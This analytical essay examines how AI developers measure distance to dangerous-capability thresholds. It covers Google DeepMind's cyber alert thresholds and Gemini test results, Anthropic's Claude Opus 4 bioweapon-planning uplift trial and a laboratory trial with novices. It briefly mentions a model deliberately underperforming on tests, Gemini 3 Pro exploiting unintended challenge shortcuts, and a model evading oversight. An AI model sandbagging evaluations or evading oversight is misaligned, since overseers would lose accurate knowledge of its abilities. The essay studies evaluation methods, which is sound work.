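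The closest comparison for the thresholds themselves comes from OpenAI, which said in September 2026 that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. That date falls between the two the superforecasters gave, but OpenAI worded its threshold differently and tested for it with different tasks, so the match is weak evidence that the superforecasters were right about Google DeepMind's levels.

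Elicitation would have changed any estimate Google DeepMind made in early 2024 of how far a model was from a capability threshold. According to the talk, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 20% higher on most of the company's tests than Gemini 1.0 Ultra had two or three months earlier. A few weeks of elicitation then added about 30%.

### Late alarms from missing hard tests

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically analyses the kind of gap found at the top of Google DeepMind's ladder. It examines how far a test-based estimate falls behind an AI system's real ability, and how long a developer might take to notice that a system had crossed a threshold.

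The analysis assumes that testers can place every test on a single scale of danger, and that each part of the scale has a *test sensitivity*, which is high where tests are good and plentiful and low where they are scarce. It also assumes that a system never passes a test above its true level, and that testers take the highest level the system passes as their estimate.

The estimate is then either correct or too low. The chance that it is too low by more than d levels is exp(−A), where A is the total test sensitivity over the top d levels the system has reached. If sensitivity is a constant k, that chance is exp(−k × d), and the estimate is too low by about 1/k levels on average.

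In Bova and colleagues' first example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold sits at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. If the tests have a sensitivity of 2 at every level, testers notice the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and testers miss the crossing just under 10% of the time. Bova and colleagues then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had built the harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the tests that started at a sensitivity of 2 and 40% for those that started at 0.5. If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance exceeds 80% for both.

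Their formula also gives the average estimate at each true level. These are the results for a sensitivity of 2:

| True level | Average estimate, hard tests in place | Average estimate, few tests above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.4 |

Without the hard tests, the estimate rises by less than one level while the system advances from level 6 to level 10. Someone who saw only the test results might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Bova and colleagues describe the same problem in one of their policy scenarios, where slowing gains could reflect either real limits or underfunded testing.

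The formula also shows why testers need alert thresholds. When a system first reaches the capability threshold, testers cannot yet have detected the crossing, because a system cannot pass tests above its own level. To get a warning in time, they have to act on a lower result. For a 95% chance of having seen that result by the time the system reaches the capability threshold, the alert threshold must be about 3/k levels lower, where k is the sensitivity. That gap is 1.5 levels when k is 2. When k is 0.5, it is six levels, which is more than the whole scale below the capability threshold in the example.

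Bova and colleagues considered how to divide a limited budget for building better tests. If testers concentrate on levels just above current systems, their errors build up over time, because each round of tests relies on the last estimate. If they concentrate on the threshold, they can't see the trend towards it and may not have safeguards ready when a system reaches it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two. They also expect competition between developers to reduce spending on new tests. In their simulation, early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but the errors then grow just past the threshold.

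They did not apply the formula to a real set of tests. They looked at tests by two independent evaluators, Apollo Research (deceptive behaviour) and METR (software skills), and found no straightforward way to work out the sensitivities. Testers usually combine several test suites, tests sometimes indicate an ability that the system lacks, and the rate of missed abilities can change as systems improve. A system that deliberately underperforms would lower the sensitivity of every test at once.

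The analysis estimates how late a developer will notice that a model has crossed a threshold, given where the threshold is on a capability scale. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 because that is the middle of their scale. A developer would have to find where the threshold falls on its own scale before it could use the formula.

### Item response models

All these methods need someone to say how hard each task is. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead estimates difficulty from the results. It places each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on a shared scale, using the values that best fit which questions each test taker got right.

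In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. A test taker has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty matches their ability, and a 10% chance on a question 2.2 units harder, because the log-odds of 10% are −2.2. Changing Irregular's cut from 50% to 10% would therefore move every model up by 2.2 units without changing their ranking.

*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the Rasch model to AI agents that each attempted 250 security tasks four times. The agents fall into three tiers, with fitted chances of 77%, 61% and 42% of solving a task in the middle of the difficulty range. Sixty-six tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) lie above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that it would solve each of them less than half the time. This is close to what a distance estimate needs, since a developer can see how many tasks are still above the agent's ability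 and how uncertain that number is.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest tasks. If no agent has solved a task, the results show that it is beyond the agents but give little indication of how far. Tasks that resemble a threshold will probably go unsolved while agents remain well short of it. The results also can't distinguish a hard task from a badly made one. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which predicts these estimates without running agents on the tasks, cautions that they may also reflect noise, overly strict grading and whether the task is feasible at all. A grader that rejects correct solutions would make the hardest tasks look harder than they are.

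In the area closest to the written thresholds, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the hazardous chemical and biological knowledge of 12 commercial models from answers to four-option questions. Knowledge rose within every model family over 41 months of releases. Each estimate comes with a standard error, which a developer could use to check whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would explain and to set a safety margin. But the questions test what a model discloses when asked directly, and Jin and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what it would recall without options to choose from. They also caution that the scale doesn't carry over from one danger to another, so a score of 1.5 in biology would not mean the same thing as a score of 1.5 in cybersecurity.

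The scale is arbitrary even within one subject. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1.5 has meaning only when compared with a particular task or model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes this point about all such hidden quantities. It measures the difficulty of its own test in bits, using a scale from information theory that has a true zero. That works for its sequence puzzles, but nobody has a comparable formula for the difficulty of growing a pathogen.

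The choice of statistical model also matters. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each question a second number, for how sharply it separates strong from weak test takers. The paper measures how safely models respond rather than dangerous ability, but the second number affects capability tests too. A model's chance of success falls from 50% to 10% over 2.2 units of ability on a question with a sharpness of 1, and over 0.7 units on a question with a sharpness of 3. The distance between those two success rates therefore varies from task to task, so the choice of cut matters again. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that ability in these statistical models is a parameter that the chosen equation defines, and that people misread results when they treat it as accuracy.

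Measuring question difficulty by human performance could help to put a threshold on such a scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes studies that did this and then scored language models against those difficulties. If undergraduates and experienced virologists answered the same questions, a developer could mark where each group falls and see where a model falls between them. This fits a threshold about matching an expert better than Anthropic's, which is about how much a model improves what a novice can do.

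The other line of work does not need a population of test takers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a language model can now rate the demands of a task from a written rubric. The difficulty scale then no longer depends on which agents took the test, and a developer can rate a task that no agent has solved. In principle, experts could use the same rubric to rate a step in a real attack, such as producing a chemical or biological agent in quantity, without anyone carrying it out. But they could not check the rating by watching models attempt the step, and a small error in the rating would move the threshold by as much as a new model might gain in months.

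## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds for cyberattack skills

A model reaches Google DeepMind's alert threshold when it does well enough on the company's task ladder, a set of graded hacking challenges. The company must then look more closely at how near the model is to the capability threshold for cyberattacks. Its leading models have been over the alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The company has since relied on harder tests, cost estimates and expert judgement to assess the remaining distance.

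### From early warning to response plan

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), a model reaches the critical capability level for cyberattacks if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this uplift against a world without generative AI, so the baseline does not rise as public chatbots improve.

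Google runs *early warning evaluations*, which test for the specific attacks in its threat models, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Google tries to give the model the tools and run-time computing power that an attacker would add. For each capability threshold, it also sets an alert threshold that comes "marginally earlier", according to its glossary.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold, consulting internal and outside experts as needed. It then writes a response plan, which usually calls for safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the capability threshold, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

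Suppose the alert threshold is 6 solved challenges out of 12, and a new model solves 8. Experts judge that a model would need skills well beyond those tested to be a real danger, so the company raises the alert threshold to 11. This avoids applying costly safeguards too early if the experts are right, but if they are wrong, the next model could solve 10 challenges and cross the capability threshold without setting off the alert.

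Google gives no figure for "distant" or for the size of the buffer. Version 3.1 no longer schedules tests by effective compute. It ties full assessments to the first release of a new model and to later versions with substantial gains. Google says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer too small.

### Eleven of 12 hard challenges

Google's cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which an AI agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes 50 challenges that Google built with an outside partner. The challenges, 12 of which count as hard, cover four skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. Each tests one bottleneck in an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw.

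Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it has given different models between 10 and 200 attempts. The last column below shows how often a model would get credit for a challenge if each attempt had a 1% chance of success.

| Model | Attempts per challenge | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 | 10% to 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 39% |
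| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% |

Because a single success is enough, two equally skilled models given different numbers of attempts could get quite different results on the hardest challenges.

The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should have lowered its score. But it also had better tools, including a custom web search, and could take more than the 40 steps per attempt that earlier models had. Google cautions that the scores are not strictly comparable and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the old conditions. That is reasonable for deciding on safeguards, but it makes any trend drawn from the two scores less reliable. Rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools would have shown how much of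 the rise came from the model.

On two of the 11 challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. Google counted both challenges as solved, and without them the score would be 9 of 12 instead of 11 of 12.

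Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for its models, so it had built 13 harder ones with the same partner. Each simulates a complete multi-stage attack. An agent might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google called this result preliminary but said it confirmed that the model was below the capability threshold. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones.

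### What 0 of 13 can support

If the 13 challenges are a random sample of all similar attacks, and the model can complete a share r of those attacks within the attempts it gets, the chance that it completes none of the 13 is (1 − r)^13. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 21%, so at 95% confidence, a score of 0 out of 13 is compatible with a model that can complete up to about one in five such attacks. A model that can complete 10% of them would still score zero about a quarter of the time.

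Google would need 59 challenges, all unsolved, to bring the upper limit below 5%. Google says the new set extends its tests to seven typical attack patterns, so each pattern has fewer than two new challenges on average. If a pattern has two challenges and the model solves neither, the true share could still be as high as 78%.

Google chose the 13 challenges to be realistic and varied, so they aren't a random sample. If they are harder than the networks attackers usually face, the true share could exceed 21%, and if they are easier, that limit is too high. The number of attempts also matters. If Google used 75 attempts on each of the new challenges, a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail every attempt at a given challenge 47% of the time. An attacker who made 500 attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed.

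A bigger problem is that Google's threshold concerns uplift, while the new challenges measure whether the model can finish an attack alone. A model might have a 90% chance of completing each of three stages of an attack and a 0.1% chance of completing the fourth. It would complete the whole attack at least once in 75 attempts only about 5% of the time, but it could greatly help a person who can do the fourth stage by handling the other three. Scoring each stage separately, as Phuong and colleagues did with milestones in 2024, would distinguish this model from one that fails at every stage.

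### From skills to the cost of an attack

Google uses the cost of an attack to connect test results to harm. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. It split each attack into seven phases and asked one or two experts per case to estimate what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

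Here is how such a calculation works, with invented numbers.

| Phase | Cost without AI | Share the model can do | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 |
| Building the attack tool | $300,000 | 50% | $150,000 |
| Delivering it to the target | $50,000 | 40% | $20,000 |
| Exploiting a flaw | $150,000 | 40% | $60,000 |
| Installing it | $50,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| Controlling it remotely | $50,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
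| Stealing or destroying data | $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | | $340,000 |

The attack now costs $660,000, so a group with $2 million can afford three attacks instead of two. If the chance of success and the damage per attack stay the same, expected harm rises by half. No phase in this example is fully automated, so the model would score 0 on an end-to-end test even though it has made attacks a third cheaper.

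The table also shows why one very strong skill may matter less than it appears. Even a model that did all the work of building the tool could save at most 30% of the total cost, because the attacker would still have to pay for the other six phases. Google therefore needs scores on several skills to estimate a total saving.

Two steps in the calculation are weak. The first converts a test score into the share of a phase that a model can do. Solving 11 of 12 hard challenges doesn't mean that a model can do 11/12 of a real attacker's work, and Google leaves that conversion to experts. The second estimates harm from costs. Past attacks show what capable groups spent, but a model may also enable groups that previously couldn't have carried out the attack at any price, and a percentage saving would not capture that. Google also has not published the cost reduction that would count as reaching its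 threshold, so an outsider can follow the method but can't calculate how far Gemini 3 Pro was from the threshold.

### A better test or a moving line

Gemini 3 Pro scored close to the maximum on the old challenges, and Google then based its verdict on new ones that the model failed. This can be read as good practice, because the old challenges tested single steps, while high-impact attacks need many steps in sequence. Bova and colleagues had already argued for adding tests near the threshold. Google also began building the new set because it expected the old one to become inadequate, rather than because it disliked a result. It kept its cyber safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro even though it judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold.

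The less charitable reading is that Google could do the same again with every new generation of models. Google did not say in its report how many of the 13 challenges a model would have to complete to reach the threshold. If the next model completes 5, Google could decide that it has reached the threshold, or it could decide that the challenges are unrealistic and commission a third set. The clause about "distant" models gives Google similar freedom over the alert threshold, because Google judges the distance.

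The replacement seems right to me for measurement purposes, but without a cut score, the second reading remains possible. If Google had written in November 2025 that a score of, say, 4 of 13 would mean the threshold was reached, a later score of 5 would have settled the question, or Google would have had to explain publicly why it was changing its mind.

The alert threshold has only two states, reached or not reached, so it could not distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported that both models had reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold, even though the hard-challenge score rose from 6 to 11.

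### Deep Think and the rewording of 2025

Google's record on weapons is harder to interpret, because the company changed its framework while reassessing a model. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first said it could not rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold, but by November, after further analysis, it said the model had not.

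Better evidence can justify reversing a "cannot rule out" finding. Under Google's rules, the first finding on Deep Think was a cautious default that called for safeguards until the company knew more. But Google's November report gave only the outcome of the further analysis, so readers cannot tell whether the finding changed because of new tests, a new threat model or a reinterpretation of old results.

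Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, less than four months before that report. Google published version 3.0 of its framework between the two, on 22 September. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest safeguards. It also shifted its assessments from capability considered in isolation towards the additional expected harm a model might cause in the real world.

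Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for weapons under the revised framework, while Deep Think had reached the one under the old framework. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, with a notable gain on those about cloning. The two models' scores did not differ significantly on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols.

Google justified the lower rating with other evidence. Experts found the model's open-ended answers generally accurate but short on novelty and on the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. Red-teamers, who tried to extract dangerous help, found that the model mainly saved time compared with searching the web. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices. It treats multiple-choice scores as a weak signal because the knowledge they test is necessary but not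 sufficient for an attack.

That reasoning may well be sound, but a reader comparing Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro has to separate the difference between the models from the change in definitions. Google could have helped by also rating Deep Think under the new definitions and explaining which results no longer counted towards the alert.

Defining a threshold by expected harm also makes a model's distance from it depend on things outside the model. Better virus defences or fewer motivated attackers could move a model further from the threshold even if its abilities stayed the same. Google calls its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain" because little historical data exists.

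### Tracked Capability Levels

In version 3.1, Google added a lower tier of thresholds, called *Tracked Capability Levels*, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. Google has set one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to evade oversight and to learn and use details of its own situation. It has set none for cyberattacks, though it says it may add more levels.

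The weapons version shows how the two tiers relate. A model reaches the tracked level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a "material risk" of attacks causing significant harm. It reaches the critical level if such help adds expected harm at severe scale. Reporting that a model is between the two levels is more informative than reporting only "alert reached".

Reaching an alert threshold means a model may soon become dangerous, while reaching a tracked level means the danger already needs safeguards, even if the possible harm is smaller. Google requires an assessment of the remaining risk at both the tracked and critical levels. At the critical level it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.

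The stealth level now ranks one tier lower than it used to, which affects comparisons between old and new reports. In November 2025, Google had an exploratory critical level for "instrumental reasoning", which applied to a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In April 2026, Google used almost identical wording for a tracked level. The change was not simply a relaxation, because Google had set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at the exploratory level, and the tracked level comes with periodic risk assessments.

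For cyberattacks, the scale still has only the alert threshold and the capability threshold. A tracked level could have described a model that makes ransomware attacks on small firms much cheaper but does little to help attack a power grid. Without that level, such a model would be grouped with every other Google model between the two thresholds.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

According to Google's card for its next Pro model, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. As before, Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold but did not provide the uplift required for the capability threshold.

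The status became less clear with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The thresholds Google names are the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

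That wording hedges twice. In its framework reporting, Google had used "cannot rule out" for a model that might be *at* a threshold, and here it uses the phrase for a model that might be *approaching* one. Read literally, the statement is weaker than what Google had already said about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because reaching an alert threshold means that the capability threshold may be near. thezvi takes it to mean that Argon may have crossed key thresholds. That stronger reading fits Google's statement that it added safeguards in response to the new capabilities and its description of a "significant step up" from earlier Gemini models.

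If the stronger reading is right, it is evidence against the suspicion that Google would keep changing the threshold. The cyber threshold had the same wording in November 2025 and April 2026, and Google would have gone from saying "not reached" to saying that it could no longer be sure. That reading gives little indication of how far the model still is from the threshold, or whether it has already reached it.

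thezvi also criticises how the leading companies reach such findings, which is increasingly by running many tests and then judging the results as a whole. He thinks their practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but argues that the approach fails if a company lacks a strong safety culture, and that none of them will commit to anything in advance. He also complains that Argon's report often gave scores without a way to tell what they meant. A cut score for the end-to-end challenges would partly address both complaints.

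Google's finding applies to Argon without its safeguards, and some users were to get a version close to that. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google planned to give vetted cyber defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, and to offer a protected version more widely later. For the defenders and Google's teams, the remaining safeguards are mostly limits on who gets access and monitoring of what they do.

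Two weeks after Argon became widely available, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and gave it first to selected security experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Carbon scored 71% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, against Argon's 68%. Under the framework, Google may skip a full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the risk, so the alert threshold needs a large enough safety margin to cover models that outsiders use before a full assessment.

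## The Claude Opus 4 trial of help to novices

Google has not said how many of its end-to-end challenges a model must complete to reach the cyberattack threshold. Anthropic did publish cutoffs of that kind for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied them to a trial that compared people working with the model to people working without it.

### From a sentence to a ratio

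Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, including its research tool and its mode for longer reasoning. Nobody received hints on how to use the software. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

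Each part of this design stood in for a phrase in the written threshold, which concerns significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds". Contractors from two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, represented those people, though Anthropic did not describe the contractors' education. Participants wrote a plan instead of making and deploying a weapon. Anthropic measured "significantly help" by *total uplift*, the average score of a group with Claude divided by the average score of the control group. The threshold sentence has no baseline, but Anthropic set one in the card as what people could achieve with tools available in 2023.

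Anthropic judged that total uplift of 5x or more would create "significant additional risk" and that 2.8x or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. It attributed both figures to its "threat analysis" but did not show how it derived them. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that its best estimates of how trial results carry over to the real world rely on a probabilistic model. The two figures may come from that model, but Anthropic did not publish its inputs.

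In Anterola and colleagues' formula, a fivefold rise in the chance of success means a fivefold rise in expected harm, if the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same. If the lines are read this way, Anthropic would accept nearly a tripling of expected harm from novices before it became concerned. But this reading holds only if a plan's score is proportional to the chance that an attack based on it would succeed, which Anthropic did not claim. It called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, where attackers also need materials, practical skill and persistence. It adopted a similar line anyway, to be cautious.

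### The scores

| Group | Average score | Total uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70x |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53x |

Anthropic had run the trial on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its previous round of testing, and that model's uplift was 1.53x under Deloitte's updated rubric. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, which covers that period, concluded that Anthropic's models could not reliably guide a novice attacker through key practical steps. The figure for Sonnet 4 may be too low, because Anthropic tested an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one it released.

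The graders found critical failures in every participant's plan, with or without Claude. An average score can hide these failures. If an attack needs every stage to succeed, a plan that scores 63% but contains one fatal mistake is no more likely to work than a plan that scores 25%. The rise from 25% to 63% therefore shows that people with Opus 4 got more of the plan right, but not that any of their plans would have worked.

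### A line no model could reach

A score normally can't exceed 100%, so a control group at 25% limits total uplift to 4x. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in an Epoch AI newsletter, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, that reaching the 5x line would take a score of 125%. They noted that the rubric might allow scores above 100%, since Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

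Anthropic also stated its upper line as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it is the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with the model. Their guess is plausible because a total uplift of 5x then equals a raw uplift of exactly 0.8. By this definition, Opus 4 would score 0.60. Raw uplift could also be just the difference between the scores. With a control group at 25%, neither measure can exceed 0.75, so no model could have reached the upper line in this form either.

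The ceiling on total uplift moves with the control group:

| Control group's score | Highest possible uplift | Score needed for 2.8x | Score needed for 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10x | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5x | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4x | 70% | 125% |
| 40% | 2.5x | 112% | 200% |

If the control group scored 40%, the uplift would fall in Anthropic's acceptable range even if people with a model wrote perfect plans. A control group might score that high because its members were better educated or the rubric was easier, and neither would make the model safer.

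A ratio of odds has no such ceiling. The odds of a 63% score are 1.70 and the odds of a 25% score are 0.33, so on that scale the uplift is 5.1x for Opus 4 and 2.2x for Sonnet 4. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's lines, which it set for ratios of scores. But the choice of scale alone changes the uplift from Opus 4 from about 2.5x to about 5x.

### How uncertain the ratio is

The scores also have wide error ranges. If "± 13" means that each true average is within 13 points of the reported one, the control group's average is between 12% and 38%, and the Opus 4 group's is between 50% and 76%. The ratio could then be anywhere from 1.3x (50 / 38), a slight benefit, to 6.3x (76 / 12), which is above the upper line. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 0.8x to 4.4x.

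Anthropic did not say what the plus-or-minus figures mean. If they instead describe how much individual participants differed from each other, an average over about nine people has a standard error of roughly 4 points. The 95% ranges are then much narrower, at about 1.8x to 3.6x for Opus 4 and 1.2x to 2.5x for Sonnet 4.

This second reading fits Anthropic's conclusions better. The range for Sonnet 4 ends below 2.8x, and Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar. The range for Opus 4 includes 2.8x, and Anthropic judged that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 met the bar. On the first reading, the trial could not have ruled this out for Sonnet 4 either.

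### Why 2.53x meant "cannot rule out"

Taken at face value, 2.53x is within the acceptable range, since it is below 2.8x. But Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which make misuse and theft of the model harder. It released Sonnet 4 with the existing, lighter safeguards.

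Part of the explanation is that Anthropic separates ruling out from *ruling in*. Ruling in means showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and it usually takes a trial with people. For Opus 4, Anthropic concentrated on ruling out and used the trial for that. A result just under the line was too weak to show that the model was safely below it.

The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, reported that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long automated tests, where Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the model out and scores above 80% as ruling it in. Although one score was above 80%, Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. On a set of knowledge questions, Opus 4 beat experts on 17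 of 33, well below the 27 that Anthropic had set as its line.

Anthropic could also act on an uncertain result because it had already done much of the work on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started preparing them for future models even though Sonnet 3.7 did not need them.

Anthropic could have subtracted 2.53 from 2.8 and reported a distance of 0.27x. With the control group at 25%, that is about 7 points of plan score, roughly half the reported ± value. But 2.8x is only the top of the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, and the threshold could be anywhere between there and 5x. Anthropic gave no rule for models in that gap, so even a perfectly measured ratio would not have shown how far Opus 4 was from "significantly help".

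### Epoch's criticism and Anthropic's defence

The impossible 5x line was part of a broader complaint by Ho and Berg, who reviewed how eight AI companies test for biological risk and found that outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust. They could not tell where Anthropic's uplift lines came from, and its rubric was not public. They accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but doubted that this explained all of it. Publishing the range of possible scores, for example, would hardly help anyone build a weapon. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test too little, because finding a risk creates extra work and delay.

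Anthropic was easier to criticise because it had disclosed more. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set no clear risk thresholds for their individual tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial of help to novices only for Anthropic.

Ho and Berg also argued that written tests leave out two large obstacles for an amateur, hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, since the available evidence could not rule out the danger. They suggested that companies run laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months.

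Three months later, Anthropic defended its approach in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The post doesn't mention Ho and Berg, the 5x line or how Anthropic set it, but it does address the doubts about written plans. Anthropic conceded that text-based trials are "imperfect proxies" but argued that they show it is plausible for AI to help a non-expert more than the internet does. It added that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group, a difference the average scores do not capture.

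Anthropic also described a 2024 laboratory pilot in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift. But all the participants did surprisingly well, even those without Claude, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The pilot had eight participants and fairly basic tasks, so it is weak evidence either way. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

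### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

That larger study appears to be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), since it lists both organisations as funders. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Opus 4 was available from the first day.

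Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five proxy tasks in a fully stocked laboratory. Their only training was in safety, plus a short course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

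Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few finishers, one more success in the AI group would have moved the ratio to almost exactly 1. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. The main result therefore rules out a very large benefit but is compatible with a moderate one.

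Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered beforehand.

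Hong and colleagues' estimate for completing the three core tasks is only 1.32x, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 across three tasks would give 2.9x, just above Anthropic's lower line, but this assumes that AI helps equally at every stage and that success at one stage doesn't depend on the same personal ability as success at the next. In the trial, the help varied from task to task and the participants varied in skill.

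The AI group made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of one task. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

### Written plans as a proxy

| | Anthropic's written-plan trial | Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
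| People per group | 8 to 10 | 76 and 77 |
| Time allowed | Up to 2 days | 8 weeks |
| AI available | One Claude model per group | Leading models from three companies |
| Measure | Average score on a plan | Share of people who succeed |
| Without AI | 25% | 6.6% |
| With AI | 63% (Opus 4) | 5.2% |
| Estimated uplift | 2.53x | 0.79x on the main measure, about 1.4x per task |

The two trials measured different things, so dividing one uplift by the other wouldn't give a valid conversion rate. In both, people with AI got further but rarely or never reached the end. Plan graders gave credit for each part a participant got right, and the laboratory results also favoured AI when Hong and colleagues counted partial steps. Anthropic's threshold concerns people who obtain and deploy a weapon, so it is closer to the laboratory trial's strict measure.

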